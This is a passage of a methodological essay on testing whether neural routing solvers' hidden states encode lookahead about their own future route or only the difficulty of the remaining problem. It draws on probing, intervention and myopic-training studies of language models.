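LEHD's decoder is different because it recomputes its embeddings at every step, but Zhang and colleagues don't report separate scores for half-built tours. In the distance task, they describe feeding the complete map into the network before reading either encoder or decoder embeddings. For the optimal-or-greedy task, they give one score per network and layer, not broken down by construction step. The 0.86 therefore doesn't show how much LEHD's hidden state contains about the last 40 stops once the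 first 60 are in place.

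## Does the hidden state track this policy's own choices or what any solver would find?

Suppose a study probed LEHD after 60 of 100 stops and found that the hidden state gave a clear conditional gain over a strong list of baseline features. Suppose also that an untrained network and a probe on the raw state both did worse. A simpler explanation would still be that the hidden state estimates how difficult the remaining stops are. Some sets of 40 stops need a longer route than others whatever the order, and no short list of features captures this exactly. A good estimate of this difficulty would predict the remaining length for this policy, and about as well for any other competent solver, without containing anything about the order in which this policy will visit the stops.

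The problem is worse for good policies. The remaining length splits into

$$C_k = C_k^* + E_k$$

where $C_k^*$ is the length of the shortest possible completion and $E_k$ is the policy's excess over it. Only $E_k$ depends on the policy. LEHD's full tours are close to the best known, so its excess midway is probably small too. Suppose that, across prefixes, the shortest completion has a standard deviation of 5 per cent of its average and the excess has one of 0.5 per cent, independently. The excess then accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance in remaining length, and a probe could reach an $R^2$ of 0.99 from difficulty alone.

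### Labelling the same states with other solvers' completions

One test keeps the policy's hidden states and changes who finishes the tour. From each prefix, the policy, another trained policy and an exact solver each produce a completion, and the study fits the same kind of probe to each set of lengths. (An ordinary exact solver can do this if one forces the tour to include a direct link between the origin and the current stop, then removes that link.)

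In a constructed example, all prefixes have the same baseline features. The shortest completion has length 2.8 for half of them and 3.2 for the other half. The policy finds it half the time and otherwise produces a completion that is 0.2 longer. A second policy does the same, but its misses are independent of the first's. The difficulty network's hidden state contains only the length of the shortest completion, and the own-route network's contains only the length of the completion its own policy will produce.

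| $R^2$ of a linear probe | Difficulty network | Own-route network |
|---|---|---|
| Policy's own length | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Second policy's length | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Shortest length | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Gain for the policy's own length, with the shortest length in the baseline | 0 | 0.20 |
| Gain for the second policy's length, with the same baseline | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty network predicts the second policy as well as its own, so its 0.80 doesn't show that it tracks its own policy's choices. The two policies' lengths differ on half of the prefixes. On that half, the difficulty network's probe for its own policy always predicts a value midway between the two lengths, such as 2.9 when they are 2.8 and 3.0, while the own-route network's probe always matches its own policy.

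If the second policy is much weaker, a probe fitted to the first policy's route lengths will predict values closer to those lengths than to the second policy's just by learning their average. A policy may also have a predictable weakness, such as poor routes on clustered maps. A hidden state that records clustering would then predict the policy's excess length without containing a route. The baseline therefore needs measures of clustering, and a second policy with the same architecture and training but a different random initialization is a stricter comparison.

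Labeling routes as well as lengths is also better, because two solvers can produce routes of nearly equal length that visit the stops in very different orders. The probe could predict which stop the policy will visit five steps later, and be scored only where the policy's stop differs from the other solvers'.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on language models, keeping the labels and changing the hidden states. Probes predicted whether a model would answer a question correctly from either its own hidden states or another model's states for the same question. On complete test sets, the model's own states gave little or no advantage. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of factual questions and 75 per cent of mathematics questions, so a probe that accurately predicted one model's success was usually right about the other's.

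Ashuach and colleagues also scored the probes only on questions where one model succeeded and the other failed. In an analysis with four models, the model's own states now led by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUC in eleven of twelve comparisons on factual questions and tied in the twelfth. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they trailed slightly for all four models. Tours may well be more like mathematics than factual questions in this respect. Whether a model recalls a fact depends partly on what it memorised, but there is nothing to recall about a random map, so most of its difficulty is probably the same for every solver.

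The probes were trained on all the questions, and a tour study with yes-or-no labels should also train on all its cases. When two models disagree, one succeeds and the other fails. A probe trained only on those cases could therefore predict that one model will succeed by detecting that the other will fail, without using any information specific to the first model.

### The same states under different rules

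A probe can also compute an answer that the hidden state doesn't contain. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested for this by changing the rules behind the labels. They trained a language model to write short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each prompt showed five starting grids and the five grids the program should turn them into. The training text included 500,000 programs but none of the intermediate grids. Probes on the hidden states predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to the start, and whether it faced an obstacle.

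A hidden state that contained only a list of the operations written so far might be enough for a good score, if the probe learned to execute the list. Jin and Rinard therefore executed the same programs under different rules and trained new probes to predict the new results from the original hidden states. One set of rules swapped left and right turns. Another changed every operation, so that "turn right" moved the robot forward, for example. A probe that merely executes a list should learn one set of rules about as easily as another. The table gives a combined accuracy for the three properties, in per cent:

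| Probe and moment | Original rules | Turns swapped | All operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, current state | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| Linear, two operations later | 60.1 | 54.3 | 52.6 |
| Two-layer network, current state | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |
| Two-layer network, two operations later | 77.3 | 75.6 | 65.6 |

Accuracy falls in every row, so the hidden states seem to contain something specific to the original rules. The size of the effect is harder to judge. Swapping the turns mostly mirrors the robot's path, so a probe could work out the new state from the original one, and the drop may understate what the model contains. Changing every operation may exaggerate the effect, because four of the five operations now turn the robot, compared with two under the original rules, and its direction may be harder for any probe to predict.

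The scores for later states, which Jin and Rinard also take as evidence that the model encodes what it has yet to write, support that claim only weakly. Two operations ahead, the best probe is right 77.3 per cent of the time, compared with 75.6 per cent for a baseline that assumes nothing will change. One operation ahead, the baseline scores 83.9 per cent and beats every probe, although it has the advantage of knowing the current state exactly.

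Even a larger lead would be ambiguous. The prompt shows where the robot has to end up and 92.4 per cent of the model's programs are correct, so the probe might be reading where any correct program would take the robot. To test this, one could label the same hidden states with the later states of the reference program used to generate each test prompt, then score the probes where that program differs from the model's.

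A tour study could borrow the idea by labelling each prefix with the length of a completion the policy has no reason to produce, such as one that always goes to the farthest unvisited stop. If adding the hidden state improved predictions of this length as much as predictions of the policy's own completion length, the probe would probably be using information about the map in the hidden state.

### Pairs of equally difficult states

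Comparing equally difficult prefixes rules out difficulty as the reason a probe separates them. In the earlier pair, the baseline features were equal, but the policy finished one prefix in 2.9 and the other in 3.3. The second prefix's remaining stops may need a longer route. If an exact solver finishes both in 2.9, that explanation fails, and the policy's route for the second prefix is 0.4 longer than the best one. Most solvers might still miss the best route for that prefix, so the pair should also match on another policy's completion.

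Such pairs are rare, but sampling several tours of the same map produces many prefixes to pair while holding the map constant. The prefixes in a pair must also differ in something the network receives. For the Attention Model, this rules out pairs that differ only in the order of the stops between the first and the current one.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) makes a similar comparison with a language model that answered logic questions. A probe on the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted whether the model's conclusion would be correct, using only answers that hadn't yet stated one. Its AUC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. On a second set of 1,164 questions, however, those probabilities combined with simple features of the question predicted correctness about as well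 as the hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to this combination raised the AUC by about 0.05, too little to rule out chance.

Comparing two answers to the same question controls for question difficulty, and the probe still ranked the correct answer above the incorrect one in 74 per cent of 73 held-out pairs. This is good evidence that the hidden state carries information about more than difficulty. It does not show that the hidden state carries information missing from the text, because the two answers already differed in their first 48 tokens, and a fine-tuned language model that read only those tokens did about as well. The same comparison was inconclusive on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on a second version of the model.

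The choice of training examples also matters. *Inside-Out* (2025) warns that a probe trained on a model's own right and wrong answers may learn to detect whether the model knows the answer to a question, which is of little use for choosing between two answers to it. Its remedy is to train on right and wrong answers to questions that the model does know. A tour probe trained across many maps could similarly learn mostly difficulty, since that's where most of the variance lies. Training it on differences between the hidden states of matched prefixes removes whatever the two have in common. Kirin uses a probe of this form to rank finished answers:

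$$s(A,B) = w \cdot (h_A - h_B)$$

### Changing the hidden state but not the tour

The tests so far show what a hidden state contains. To find out whether the policy uses it, one can keep the map and the prefix fixed, change the hidden state, and let the policy continue. For a linear probe $\hat y = w \cdot h + b$, the smallest change that moves the prediction to a new value $y'$ is

$$h' = h + \frac{y' - \hat y}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

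Suppose the probe predicts whether the policy will visit the northern or the southern cluster first. If the policy uses the information the probe reads, editing the hidden state to change the prediction from south to north should make the policy visit the northern cluster first. Remaining length is a poor target for this test because no edit can shorten a completion that is already the shortest possible.

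The prediction has to be specific because a difficulty signal might also affect the next choice. There would be no particular reason, though, to expect that signal to send the tour north. Nainani and colleagues count an internal feature as planning for a later word only if the feature promotes that word and suppressing the feature early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and removes the later word from the output. If the feature affects the output only just before the word appears, they call it improvisation.

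Most of the routing solvers discussed here have no memory, which limits what the experiment can find. The Attention Model discards the glimpse once it has chosen a stop, so under deterministic decoding, a change to the glimpse can alter the later route only if it changes the next stop. One could instead change the stop embeddings, which do persist, but the result would be hard to interpret because the policy might build a sensible tour as if a stop had moved.

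Large changes can also simply damage the network. When suppressing a feature produces nonsense, Nainani and colleagues label the case "can't say". Damage to a routing solver doesn't produce obvious nonsense, because the mask guarantees a valid tour however poor the choices. A study should therefore apply random changes of the same size and check how often those send the tour north.

A failed intervention is weak evidence as well. Kirin steered the language model along probe directions, but the model's answers didn't improve. The model might not use those directions, or it might store the same information elsewhere, as LEHD seems to do with dimension 31.

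### Did training prepare the state for later steps?

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons training might put forward-looking information into the hidden state. Under pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will be useful at later steps, even if it doesn't help with the present prediction. Under breadcrumbs, the features that help most with the present prediction also happen to help later.

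A transformer's later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones, so during normal training an error at a later word also adjusts the earlier computations. This can train the network to pre-cache. In what Wu and colleagues call myopic training, later positions can still read earlier hidden states, but each position's error adjusts only that position's computation. The difference in loss between the myopic and normal networks measures how much pre-caching helps.

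They first built a task that rewards pre-caching. At each position $n$ the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\,x_n$$

The network only has to copy its input when the switch is 0, but it needs the sines of the ten previous inputs when the switch is 1. A two-layer network can compute each sine in its first layer as the input arrives, then add up the ten stored values later. Without this pre-caching, it has to compute all ten sines at once in its last layer.

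With $p = 0.1$, the loss (divided by $p$) was 0.016 after normal training and 0.97 after myopic training, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. The normally trained network pre-cached the sines even though about 35 per cent of them are never needed at that setting. Linear probes found $\sin(10x_n)$ in its first layer. This is unusually clear evidence that the network computed the sine, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation, so a linear probe couldn't have computed it from the input.

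On ordinary text the difference was small. A GPT-2 network with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier words scored 5.33, so the myopic network kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of context. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what GPT-2 does. In the Pythia family of language models, the gap in loss grew as models went from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and they consider pre-caching no longer negligible in the largest. But the Pythia runs started from normally trained networks, so part of that gap could come from switching methods.

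Multiplication depended more on pre-caching. When Wu and colleagues padded the numbers with extra zeros, a normally trained network multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly 99 per cent of the time. The myopic network was correct 5 per cent of the time, down from 39 per cent with less padding. The normal network seems to have used the extra positions for calculation, which myopic training does not reward.

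These are small networks by current standards. In a later paper, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny language models on children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is about six times as large as GPT-2's. The texts and networks differ too much for a direct comparison, but model size clearly isn't the only factor that affects the gap.

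Rofin and colleagues identify a third source of forward-looking information. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a computation learned because it helps at one position will also run at others where it has no immediate use. Myopic training doesn't prevent this. To remove this effect, they trained networks with separate weights for earlier and later positions.

They then measured all three sources in a network that plays Othello. For squares that don't affect which moves are legal next, the immediate prediction had no clear effect on how well the network represented them. The 95 per cent interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the contribution of pre-caching and 2.93 to 9.91 for that of shared weights. Shared weights therefore seem to have contributed more, and a study that compared only normal and myopic training would have missed their contribution.

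Being able to decode later words from a hidden state isn't a reliable sign of pre-caching either. Rofin and colleagues fitted linear maps from a hidden state in Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, to words up to five places further ahead. Features that mainly affected later predictions contributed less to these maps than features that mainly affected the next word, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

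There is also some evidence that preparing for later words interferes with predicting the next one. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) gave transformers one set of hidden states for predicting the next word and another for later positions to read. At 1.7 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 2.458 to 2.390. A version with the same extra computation but no separation reached 2.410, so the separation seems to account for about 0.02 of the improvement. Separating the two roles should bring little benefit if the best features for predicting the next word were always the best for later words too.

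### A myopic routing policy

The equivalent control for routing proposed here is adapted from the language-model experiments, not based on results on tours. Many routing solvers pass no information between steps, so there is no connection to block. The network of Drakulic and colleagues processes each remaining problem from scratch and learns each choice from its own label, so it is already myopic in this sense. Any information about later stops in its hidden state must come from breadcrumbs or from using the same weights at every step.

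In the Attention Model and POMO, all steps use the same stop embeddings, so all steps shape them during training. Blocking the later steps' influence would require a separate encoder pass for each step. The reward is also an obstacle, because rewarding each choice only for the length of the next leg would remove the influence of later steps but also teach the network the nearest-stop rule. By contrast, the myopic language models are still trained to predict the correct next word, and only the incentive to prepare for later words is removed.

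A fair control would therefore start with a policy that passes hidden states from one step to the next, such as a recurrent one, and train it to imitate optimal tours so that every step has its own target. A second, myopic copy would have the same architecture, data and initial weights, but its training would block the error at each step from adjusting the hidden states of earlier steps. The study would compare the copies' tour quality and the conditional gain when probes predict stops several steps ahead. If the gain were smaller in the myopic copy, normal training would probably have taught the first copy to prepare information for later steps. A third copy, with the same blocking but separate weights for early and late steps, would show how much of the gain depends on shared weights. Much of it could, because every step of a tour poses the same kind of problem with one stop fewer.

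A gain that remained in all three copies would still count as lookahead in the sense used here. In the earlier line example, the van has reason to skip the nearest stop only because doing so makes the rest of the tour shorter. The most useful information for making that choice well at the present step is therefore itself a forecast of the remaining route.
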